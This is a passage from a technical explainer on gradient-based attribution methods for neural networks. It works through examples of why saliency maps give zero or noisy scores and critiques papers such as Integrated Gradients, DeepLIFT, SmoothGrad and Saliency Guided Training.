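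- from $x$ to $u$: $-1$
- from $u$ to $h$: $(-1)/(-2)=\tfrac12$
- from $h$ to the output: $-1$

Their product is $\tfrac12$, and the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The derivative of $h$ with respect to $u$ is 0 at the input because the unit is off there, but the unit was on at the baseline, so the ratio of the change in $h$ to the change in $u$ is not 0. In the two-input version, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give each input 0.5.

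DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that its scores can depend on how a function is built. They give two networks that compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $(3,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the Rescale rule gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for the first network and $(2,-1)$ for the second. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 1. Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the overall function, which is the same for both. This difference between the methods matters when comparing networks, since training could reach the same function with different weights.

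### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Smilkov and colleagues define it as

$$\hat g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_j)}{\partial x},\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. They designed it to reduce visual noise, which they attribute to gradients that fluctuate over tiny distances, and they treat saturation as a separate problem for other methods.

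Still, wide noise can reach past the edge of a flat region. In the worked function, the gradient is 1 for noisy copies that land below $x=1$ and 0 for the rest, so the expected average gradient is the probability of landing below 1. With $\sigma=1$ that is about 0.16, and even unlimited noise could only raise it to 0.5. This average is the slope of a blurred version of the function, not a share of the output.

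Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range usually gave the best saliency maps, with little visible improvement beyond 50 samples. If the range here is 0 to 2, $\sigma$ would be between 0.2 and 0.4, and the expected score would be at most 0.006. Even at 0.4, about 73% of runs with 50 samples would have no noisy copy on the slope and return exactly 0.

Adding more noise can also push copies of the input outside its valid range. For $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, noise with $\sigma=1$ puts about 16% of the copies below 0, where the function is extremely steep. The expected average slope is about 9,040, although the slope never exceeds 5 for $x \ge 0$. If negative inputs cannot occur, the score reflects behaviour that no real input would produce. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's image maps to samples outside the valid range,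 and reports a proportion of such samples as high as 12.62%.

| Method | Calculation for $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$ | Score | Score for $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at 2 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 2 × average slope of ½ | 1 | 0.993 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 2 × multiplier of ½ | 1 | 0.993 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=1$ | probability of landing below 1 | 0.16 | about 9,040 |

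### When the baseline is also in the flat region

The scores of 1 in the table depend on the baseline. If we move it from 0 to 1.5, the line from 1.5 to 2 lies in the flat region, and Integrated Gradients returns $0.5\times 0=0$. DeepLIFT also returns 0, because the unit is off at both ends and its output doesn't change. A baseline $b$ below 1 gives a score of $1-b$, and a baseline of 1 or more gives 0.

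The arithmetic is correct in both methods. The output is 1 at both 1.5 and 2, so there is no difference to explain. The baseline has to represent the absence of the feature, and 1.5 may be a poor choice for that.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score close to 0 and carries no signal of its own, such as a black image. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" fell to 0. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would include traces of it.

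For the baseline on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the expected background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of each sequence. When the baseline is a black image, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is 0 at every black pixel. Integrated Gradients therefore gives those pixels a score of 0 and, like gradient times input, cannot highlight the black ball.

Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients can also divide the credit differently for two reasonable baselines. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, it gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$, but $(0,1)$ from $(1,0)$, because only $x_2$ differs between that baseline and the input.

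Even with a good baseline, a feature that matters can get zero attribution. One example is $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Along the whole line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. The Rescale rule gives the same result. But setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The sensitivity axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, and here both do.

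Sundararajan and colleagues point out that averaging over the orders in which the features could change gives each feature $\tfrac12$, and they consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues were less satisfied with the Rescale result because it hides the relevance of one input, so they proposed RevealCancel, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

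### Second derivatives and flat paths

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) present a case where Integrated Gradients fails because the function is flat along the path from baseline to input. Their function is $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, with input $(0,0)$ and baseline $(-1,-1)$. Along the path, $x_1+x_2-2$ rises from $-4$ to $-2$, so the ReLU stays off and both features score 0. However, raising $x_1$ alone to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

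The example shows less than they claim. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 0. Here Integrated Gradients misses only the effect of going beyond the input, which it is not designed to measure. When a ReLU network's output differs between the baseline and the input, the gradient cannot be 0 along the whole line between them, so the method never misses the entire difference.

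HETA, their alternative for language models, scores each token of the prompt by its effect on the prediction of a target token. The score is

$$\text{score}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma D_i)$$

where $M_i$ weights the token by how much information flows from it to the target through the model's attention layers. $S_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes, and $D_i$ measures how far the predicted probabilities shift when the token is masked. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the two.

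Second derivatives help where the function still curves. For $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, the second derivative is $-0.168$, five times the gradient in magnitude. In a flat ReLU region, the function is constant, so second derivatives are also 0. Only masking could reveal an effect there, and only if it moved the input out of the flat region. In the example above, masking a feature by setting it to 0 would change nothing, because both features are already 0.

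Pramanik and colleagues report large gains with HETA. One measure records how much the output distribution shifts when they perturb the input according to the scores, and higher is better. On this measure, HETA scored 10.3 and Integrated Gradients 1.87 for the language model GPT-J on a test of long-range word associations.

They also built 2,000 passages, each joining an irrelevant story excerpt to a scientific passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by its attribution on the relevant part minus its attribution on the story. HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10 across four models, compared with $-0.41$ to $-0.28$ for Integrated Gradients.

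Those HETA scores cannot be on the scale the paper defines. HETA's attributions are never negative, and the paper normalises them to sum to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1. The size of HETA's advantage is therefore unclear. The experiments also did not examine tokens with zero gradients separately, so they don't show whether flat regions caused the older methods' poor results.

### Giving less weight to flat parts of the path

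A different criticism of Integrated Gradients applies when the output is flat along only part of the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) shows an image for which the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth of the path. Integrated Gradients gives the remaining points the same weight as those in the first fifth, although the output barely changes there.

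This makes no difference in the one-feature example, where those points contribute 0 anyway. With several features, the individual gradients can be large while their effects on the output cancel. Walker and colleagues regard such gradients as noise, and multiply each point's gradient by the rate at which the output changes along the line:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

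They state this as a new sensitivity axiom for paths, under which a point should contribute to the scores only if the output is changing there. They also place more sample points where the output grows quickly, to spend more of the computation there.

On 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, their method beat Integrated Gradients and three other path methods in all twelve comparisons. One test deletes pixels from most to least important and averages the remaining class probability, so lower is better. On ResNet-101, their method scored 0.108, compared with 0.181 for Integrated Gradients. In the reverse test, which restores pixels to a blurred image, the score improved from 0.498 to 0.592.

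In a separate comparison on the same network, the weighting alone raised the restoration score from 0.513 to 0.546 with evenly spaced points. Adding the new spacing raised it to 0.586, so the spacing contributed slightly more than the weighting. Both tests rely on partly erased or blurred images, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a network's output may change simply because such images look unlike its training data.

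The weighting can break completeness, the requirement that scores sum to the change in output. In the worked function, the slope is 1 and the output changes at a rate of 2 over the first half of the line, which gives a score of $2\times\tfrac12\times1\times2=2$, although the output rose by only 1. Walker and colleagues say that their method keeps the axioms of Integrated Gradients, including completeness, but this example contradicts them. (They also give the Integrated Gradients score for this function as 2, but their own formula yields 1.) From a baseline of 1.5, their method returns 0, like the others.

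It can also create a false zero. Consider

$$f=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1)$$

at $(2,2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. In the second half of the line, $x_1$ pushes the output up exactly as fast as $x_2$ pushes it down, so the output stays at 1. Integrated Gradients gives $(4,-3)$. Integrated Decision Gradients gives $(2,0)$, although lowering $x_2$ from 2 to 1 would raise the output to 4. Gradients that cancel along one particular line are not always noise.

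### Assigning the missing part to the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the output without using a baseline. They start from an exact identity for ReLU networks, in which $b$ stands for all the biases:

$$f(x;b)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The first sum is gradient times input. The second is whatever that leaves out, divided among the biases.

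The worked function has one bias inside the ReLU and one outside it, both equal to 1. The outer bias sets the function's maximum value. At $x=2$ the unit is off, so the input and the inner bias both receive 0, while the outer bias receives $1\times1=1$. At $x=0.5$ the unit is on, and the input receives 0.5, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias $-1$. At each point, the terms add up to the output.

This attributes the output of 1 at $x=2$ to a bias, which is the output's maximum value. But it assigns nothing to $x$ for raising the output to that value. The feature's score is still 0, which violates the sensitivity axiom.

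In an image network, the biases belong to units that respond to particular regions, so Srinivas and Fleuret can draw the bias terms as maps. Their method, FullGrad, takes absolute values, rescales each layer's maps, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them to the map of gradient times input. A region can then appear in the combined map even if its pixels have zero gradients. The rescaling does not preserve the exact sum, so Srinivas and Fleuret describe the combined map as an approximation of the full set of terms.

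### When zero is the right answer

Critics of the gradient assume that a score should explain the difference between the input and a baseline. As a measure of local sensitivity, the gradient of 0 is correct, because moving $x$ from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1. For someone who wants to know whether a slight measurement error could change the prediction, 0 is the right score, and the score of 1 from Integrated Gradients would wrongly suggest that it could.

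Shrikumar and colleagues consider the gradient's lack of a reference input a weakness, because the gradient ignores how the output behaves over a range of inputs. Using no reference also has an advantage, since the result cannot depend on the choice of reference.

Srinivas and Fleuret treat the two aims as separate notions of importance, which they call local and global attribution. They study piecewise-linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. Their local condition, weak dependence, requires the saliency map to stay the same throughout each linear piece. Their global condition, a broad form of completeness, requires that the map and the input together determine the output. They prove that, in general, no saliency map can satisfy both conditions for a piecewise-linear function.

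The conflict arises because a linear piece with $D$ features has $D$ slopes and one constant, while a map has only $D$ entries. On a flat piece, for example, the gradient is 0 whether the output is 1 or 5.

They also show a drawback of completeness. In one of their examples, the slopes are $(3,1)$ throughout a region, so the output there responds more to $x_1$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(10,6)$ at $(4,4)$ but $(2.5,3.5)$ at $(1.5,1.5)$, which reverses the ranking. The example function jumps between regions, which a ReLU network's output cannot do. But the reversal comes from including slopes from regions that the line from the baseline crosses before reaching this one, and that happens in real networks too.

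The error is therefore in taking a zero gradient as proof that the network doesn't use the feature. This mistake is especially easy to make when comparing checkpoints, because the gradient can be 0 both for a feature the network has not yet learned to use and for one that has saturated. Changing the feature by a larger amount can distinguish the two cases. In the worked example, lowering $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the same change has no effect in a network that ignores $x$.

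## Which parts of an image receive little or no gradient

In an image's saliency map, pixels with little or no gradient form dark areas. Saturation is one cause, and in convolutional networks the way the layers are connected can be another. But an empty background can produce a bright, speckled map.

### The receptive field

A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position of its input. Each unit therefore depends only on a small window of the layer below. Stacking layers widens the window, so after three layers with 3×3 kernels, a unit depends on a 7×7 block of pixels. This block is the unit's receptive field, and the unit's gradient is exactly 0 for every pixel outside it.

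This matters most for networks with a separate output for each part of the image, such as segmentation networks, which label every pixel. A classifier's logit usually combines units from all over the image, so its receptive field covers the whole image.

The gradient is also uneven inside the receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo et al., 2017) explains this by counting paths. In a one-dimensional network with three layers, kernels of width 3 and all weights equal to 1, the seven pixels in a unit's receptive field reach it by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has 1, which makes the gradient 49 times as large at the centre as at the corner.

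With more layers, the shape approaches a Gaussian bell curve. For $n$ layers with kernels of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

while the full receptive field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. With 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels in a field 41 pixels wide. If the weights are random, the gradient averages to 0, but its variance has the same bell shape. Luo and colleagues call the region where the gradient isn't negligible the effective receptive field.

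They also found that this region grows with training. In a network that segmented street scenes from the CamVid dataset, the top units had a theoretical receptive field of 505×505 pixels. Their effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, so its area more than doubled. The region also clearly grew in a second network, trained on CIFAR-10 to 89% accuracy, but the paper shows this only in a figure. They compared only the start and end of training, so the growth could have been steady or finished early.

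Greater depth does not always enlarge the region. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted bell curves to the gradients of trained ResNets, a family of image networks. The horizontal standard deviation was 65 pixels with 50 layers, 60 with 101 and 61 with 152, although the theoretical field widened from 427 to 1,451 pixels. Luo and colleagues instead derived square-root growth, but they assumed random weights and no skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it). ResNets have skip connections, which Luo and colleagues say make the effective field smaller.

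The bell curve with its central peak describes the gradient of a single unit. A logit that averages units over all positions sums many shifted copies of this curve, which largely evens out the gradient in the interior of the image. Pixels at the edge still feed into fewer units than pixels in the middle.

### Max pooling and strides

Max pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a 2×2 window contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the output is 0.9. A slight change to any of the other three values doesn't alter the output, so the whole gradient goes to the position holding 0.9.

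Applying 2×2 max pooling directly to the pixels would leave three quarters of them with no gradient. Usually a convolution comes first, so fewer pixels are affected. With a 3×3 convolution, the four positions in a pooling window depend on a 4×4 block of pixels, and the position with the largest value depends on nine of them. Neighbouring windows may pass gradient to the other seven. A pixel receives no gradient only if none of the positions that depend on it has the largest value in its window, and which positions have the largest values depends on the image.

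Strides produce a fixed pattern in the gradient. A layer with stride 2 moves its kernel two positions at a time, so a 1×1 kernel skips three quarters of the positions, and they receive no gradient through that layer. A 3×3 kernel covers every position, but unevenly. Along each axis, positions alternate between being covered once and twice, so in two dimensions each position is covered one, two or four times.

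Several such layers in a row can produce a checkerboard pattern of stronger and weaker gradients. Kim and colleagues found one in trained ResNets after averaging the positive part of the gradient over many images, and they describe the weak pixels as partially dead. They then enlarged the kernels to even sizes, such as 4×4, by adding weights initialized to 0, and trained the networks further on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. An even-sized kernel with stride 2 uses every position equally often, except near the border. The checkerboard disappeared in the example they show.

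Classification accuracy fell slightly after this change, so the uneven pattern did no harm on that task. However, the pattern made small alterations to an image harder to detect. A checkerboard in a saliency map therefore reflects a real difference in sensitivity, but does not show what the picture contains.

### Features the network has learned to ignore

A dark area may also mean that training has made the network insensitive to those pixels. People usually hope this is the reason, but irrelevant areas aren't always dark.

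Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, 2019) replaced the upper-left 10×10 corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random noise. The noise carried no information about the class, and training on these images did not significantly change a convolutional network's accuracy. The network's saliency maps were still nonzero in the corner. The researchers looked only at the inner 8×8 pixels, whose first-layer windows lie entirely within the corner, to exclude influence from the rest of the image.

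A nonzero gradient proves that the output depends on the pixel, so the saliency map was accurate about this network, contrary to the paper's conclusion that saliency maps can be untruthful. The experiment shows that training had not made the network ignore the corner completely. Weight sharing is a plausible reason, because the kernels that detect edges elsewhere also respond to noise in the corner, and later layers have to cancel that response.

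### Why a blank background need not give a blank map

Random noise at least gives training a reason to reduce the network's sensitivity, since it disturbs the predictions. A pixel that is 0 in every training image gives no such reason. In a fully connected first layer, where each pixel has its own weight to every unit, plain gradient descent changes the weight from pixel $i$ to unit $j$ by

$$\Delta W_{ji}=-\eta\,\delta_j x_i$$

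where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_j$ is the loss gradient at the unit's weighted sum. If $x_i$ is always 0, the change is always 0, and the weight keeps its random initial value. Momentum doesn't alter this, because it only accumulates past gradients, which were all 0.

The map's value at that pixel is $g_i=\sum_j W_{ji}\,\delta_j$. The $\delta_j$ come from the trained layers above and are generally not 0, so the map combines learned values with untrained random weights. The same structure appears in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024), which expands a ReLU network's output into a sum over paths through active units. Every path from a pixel includes one of that pixel's first-layer weights.

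Because the pixel is always 0 during training, its weights never affect the network's output, so the rest of the network develops independently of them. If the initial weights are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, then on an image where the pixel is 0, $g_i$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $s\lVert\delta\rVert$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the vector of all $\delta_j$. In a loss map, this noise therefore fades with the rest of the map as the output error shrinks.

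We can add such a pixel to the two-unit network from the first section. Let $x_3$ be 0 in all the training data, with initial weights of 0.3 to the first unit and $-0.2$ to the second. At $(2,3,0)$ the values of $\delta$ are $-0.538$ and $0.269$, so the loss gradient for $x_3$ is

$$0.3\times(-0.538)+(-0.2)\times0.269=-0.215$$

The full map is $(-1.345,\,0.807,\,-0.215)$. The third entry looks like evidence for class A, although the network has learned nothing about $x_3$. The entry still describes the network correctly, because setting $x_3$ to 1 would lower the loss from 0.313 to 0.153. A stray mark there on a test image could therefore change the prediction.

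### Weight decay, mean subtraction and shared weights

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, including weights that receive no gradient from the data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, each step multiplies such a weight by 0.99995. About 61% of its initial value remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, 95% would remain even after 100,000 steps, so weight decay clears the background of the saliency map only if training is long enough for the learning rate and decay coefficient used.

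Mean subtraction makes blank pixels nonzero. The usual standardisation for MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black, subtracts the mean brightness, 0.1307, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.3081. A black pixel becomes

$$\frac{0-0.1307}{0.3081}\approx-0.42$$

An always-black pixel's weights now receive updates, but this doesn't remove the noise. All always-black pixels have the same value on every image, so plain gradient descent changes a given unit's weights for these pixels by the same amount. The random differences between those weights remain, and the map shows the original speckle plus a common offset. Subtracting a separate mean for each pixel would set always-black pixels back to 0, and their weights would again stay untrained.

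A convolutional first layer applies the same kernels to the background and the digits, so training changes their weights even if the corners are always empty. Where the input is 0 throughout a kernel's window, the unit's weighted sum equals its bias. If the bias is positive, the unit is on and passes gradient to the empty area through learned weights, so learned structure can appear there. If no kernel has a positive bias, all these units are off, and the map is exactly 0 at every pixel that lies only in empty windows.

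Noise from the initial weights can still enter at a later fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position. In an area that is always empty, a unit with a positive bias has the same output on every image. As with the standardised pixels, training shifts the weights from these positions together, so their initial differences remain.

Multiplying the gradient by the input hides the noise when black is 0. In the example, the third entry becomes $0\times(-0.215)=0$. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a black baseline hide it too. None of these methods changes the network's sensitivity to a stray mark. If a program multiplies the gradient by the standardised value instead, the factor is $-0.42$ and the noise stays visible.

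### Training the network to suppress unimportant gradients

Smilkov and colleagues say that raw gradient maps match the regions people consider meaningful only roughly at best. Most remedies change how the map is computed, but Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) change the network in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*.

For each training batch, their method computes the input gradients and selects a fixed share of features with the lowest values. For images, it replaces them with random values from the valid range, giving a masked input $\tilde X$. The network then processes both versions, and training minimises

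$$L\big(f(X),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predicted probabilities match and grows as they move apart. To keep it small, the network has to become insensitive to the replaced pixels. In a fully connected network, the random replacements would also train the weights of always-black pixels, because those pixels would no longer be 0.

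The paper's formula sorts signed gradients from smallest to largest, so taken literally it would mask features with strongly negative gradients first. The paper's stated aim is to remove features with gradients near 0, which requires sorting by absolute value.

Ismail and colleagues masked half the features in three image datasets, including BIRD, which contains photographs of 260 bird species, and averaged each result over five runs. For the pixel-removal test on MNIST, they blacked out pixels, starting with those the gradient ranked highest, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the highest-ranked pixels matter most, accuracy falls quickly and the area is small.

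| Data and measure | Ordinary training | Saliency Guided Training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| BIRD, accuracy | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| MNIST, area after pixel removal (lower is better) | 3,360.4 | 1,817.6 |

The area fell by 46% with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning an ordinary network with the new method gave an area of 2,258.8. These areas come from different networks as well as different maps, so part of the improvement could come from the new network relying on fewer pixels. A cleaner map from the new network also doesn't show that the old map misrepresented the old network.

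The results for text were mixed. On film reviews, removing the words ranked highest by the gradient lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. A second test kept only the highest-ranked words, where a smaller drop in probability is better. On film reviews, the drop shrank from 0.042 after ordinary training to 0.013. On the other two text datasets, keeping randomly chosen words gave a smaller drop than keeping the highest-ranked words under either kind of training.

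The researchers could check this more directly on synthetic time series, because they knew which features were informative. For a convolutional network, the gradient's advantage over random scores rose from 0.106 to 0.168 in precision and from 0.125 to 0.171 in recall. For Transformers, nine of the twelve average scores across six attribution methods got worse.

The method also slows training and doubles the memory needed. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took about 75 seconds instead of 24, and training needed 124 epochs instead of 118, so the total time was about 3.3 times as long.

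Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) later found smaller benefits in *SaliencyDecor*. When they repeated the pixel-removal test on MNIST, Saliency Guided Training reduced the area by 17%, from 5,353.33 to 4,458.52. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 94.59% to 92.77%, a larger loss than Ismail and colleagues reported, though accuracy rose slightly on three other datasets. They were proposing a rival method, which scored better in their tests.

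Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the training also protects against adversarial attacks. One attack shifts every MNIST pixel by up to 0.25 according to the sign of its loss gradient. Accuracy under this attack was 27.88% after ordinary training, 51.79% after the new training with 30% of the features masked, and 44.29% with 50% masked. Guesmi and colleagues note that an earlier study had found no such protection. All three of their attacks follow the input gradient, which the new training suppresses, so some of the apparent robustness could come from less useful gradients, as in the network that Croce and Hein examined. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help to distinguish this effect from real robustness.

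## How the map changes from the untrained to the trained network

A pixel that is black in every training image can keep its random first-layer weights throughout training. Every other pixel's weights also start out random, but training adds a learned part to them, and the saliency map shows both.

### Initial noise and learned structure

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output, such as the difference between the logits of two classes:

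$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ holds the first-layer weights of unit $j$, and $a_j$ is its output weight. Units that are off pass no gradient, so

$$\nabla_x f=\sum_{j\ \text{on}}a_j w_j$$

The map is the transposed first-layer weight matrix times the output weights of the active units. Each unit's first-layer weight vector $w_j$ has the same shape as an input, so the map is a weighted sum of images, one per active unit.

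Each step of plain gradient descent changes $w_j$ by a multiple of every input in the batch. After any number of steps, therefore,

$$w_j=w_j^{(0)}+\sum_n c_{jn}\,x_n$$

where $w_j^{(0)}$ is the random starting vector and $c_{jn}$ is the total push that training example $n$ has given unit $j$. Substituting this into the gradient splits the map in two:

$$\nabla_x f=\sum_{j\ \text{on}}a_j w_j^{(0)}+\sum_n\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{on}}a_j c_{jn}\Big)x_n$$

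Before training, the map contains only the first term, which is noise from the initial weights. Training adds the second term, a weighted sum of training inputs with both positive and negative coefficients. For handwritten digits, this second term is an overlay of digits.

The noise term changes during training because the output weights change and units switch on or off. Subtracting the untrained network's map from the trained network's map therefore doesn't isolate the learned part. Separating the noise term from the learned part exactly requires saving the initial first-layer weights and passing the trained network's backward signal through them.

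The same split holds in deeper networks if the first layer is fully connected, with $a_j$ replaced by the gradient arriving at each first-layer unit. In a convolutional first layer, training adds combinations of image patches to the kernels. Weight decay shrinks the initial term. Optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step separately, so what they add is no longer an exact combination of inputs.

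### A four-pixel example

The simplest case is a network with no hidden layer. Let $f=z_A-z_B=w\cdot x$, so the gradient of $f$ is $w$ at every input. The initial weights are $(0.3,-0.2,0.1,0.25)$, and the training data are one image of class A, $(1,1,0,0)$, and one of class B, $(0,1,1,0)$.

The initial outputs are 0.1 and $-0.1$, so the two images have output errors of equal size. Each step on the full data then adds some multiple of the class A image and subtracts the same multiple of the class B image. This keeps the errors equal, so at every point in training

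$$w=(0.3,-0.2,0.1,0.25)+c\,(1,0,-1,0)$$

where $c$ starts at 0 and grows. When $c$ reaches 5, the map is $(5.3,-0.2,-4.9,0.25)$. The first and third pixels, which distinguish the classes, now dominate.

The other two entries have not changed, because the second pixel is bright in both images, so the contributions cancel, and the fourth is always black. After normalisation, however, the fourth entry appears to fade from 83% of the largest entry to 5%. Structure emerges in this example because the learned part outgrows the noise, all of which remains.

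### Logit gradients can grow while loss gradients shrink

Up to sign, the loss gradient is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by the output error. The table lists the sum of the absolute values of each gradient's entries. Its last column is for a new class B image that looks exactly like the class A training image, so the network misclassifies it.

| $c$ | Training loss | Size of the gradient of $f$ | Size of the loss gradient, class A training image | Size of the loss gradient, misclassified image |
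|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.287 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 4.65 | 0.51 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 10.65 | 0.06 | 10.59 |

On the training image, the loss gradient grows while the margin is small and then shrinks. On the misclassified image, the error approaches 1, so the loss gradient keeps growing with the weights.

Measurements on real networks show both tendencies. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) studied a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. They used the gradients of all the outputs to compute the largest rate of change at each training input, then took the maximum over those inputs as a lower bound on the constant.

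In a fully connected ReLU network, the lower bound grew 63-fold from initialisation to the end of training with hidden layers of 256 units, and 40-fold with 65,536 units. Both figures are averages of four runs on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. Growth seemed to level off late in training.

Cross-entropy pushes logits to keep growing, which could explain the increase. But Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which does not have this effect on logits. They also confirmed the trend on ImageNet with a ResNet and a vision transformer, an image network built on attention layers.

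The maximum comes from the most sensitive training input, so a typical map may grow much less. Khromov and Singh warn that the average over inputs can be far below the maximum. In a two-feature example, they found the steepest slopes near the decision boundary.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) tracks the average sum of the loss gradient's absolute values during training. The experiments used convolutional networks and CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256×256 pixels. After about 50 epochs, the sum fell steadily on training images but rose on test images. A decrease on training images is therefore weak evidence about maps of new images.

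Meanwhile, the test loss rose in networks trained with little or no protection against adversarial attacks, even as test accuracy improved. A few increasingly confident mistakes could explain this, as in the last column of the table. The paper instead suggests that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training. Its averages combine correct and incorrect predictions, so they don't show which explanation is right.

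The paper also derives the size of the gradient before training. In a ReLU network with a standard random initialisation, the length of a logit's gradient vector does not depend on the number of input features $d$, so a typical entry is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. Enlarging an image from 32×32 to 256×256 multiplies the number of pixels by 64, which makes a typical entry about 8 times smaller and the sum of absolute values about 8 times larger. Comparing this sum between networks therefore requires accounting for image size.

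How gradients change during training also depends on the architecture. In another CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper, networks with average pooling had gradients about ten times larger after training than at initialisation, unlike networks with strided layers. The reason is unknown. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes how the Lipschitz constant changes during training as an open problem that only a few studies have examined.

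### The average gradient outer product

To follow the pattern across a whole dataset, we need a summary of many maps. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the average gradient outer product:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^{T}$$

This matrix has one row and one column per input feature. The entry for features $i$ and $k$ is the average product of their gradients, so each diagonal entry is the mean squared gradient of one feature. The diagonal, displayed as an image, is a saliency map for the whole dataset.

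Averaging squared gradients gives more weight to rare, large gradients than averaging absolute values does. For example, a gradient of 0.1 on every input and a gradient of 10 on one input in a hundred, with zero on the rest, both have a mean absolute value of 0.1, so they tie under the knot study's formula. Their mean squares are 0.01 and 1.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that, throughout training, $G$ is proportional to $W^{T}W$, where $W$ is the first-layer weight matrix. They call this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is a simplifying assumption) and make the same claim for later layers. Each diagonal entry of $W^{T}W$ is the sum of one feature's squared first-layer weights, so if the claim holds, features with large weights also have large average gradients.

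Some similarity between the two matrices follows from the chain rule. If $\delta(x)$ is the gradient of the output at the first layer's weighted sums, then $\nabla f(x)=W^{T}\delta(x)$ and

$$G=W^{T}\Big(\frac1n\sum_p\delta(x_p)\,\delta(x_p)^{T}\Big)W$$

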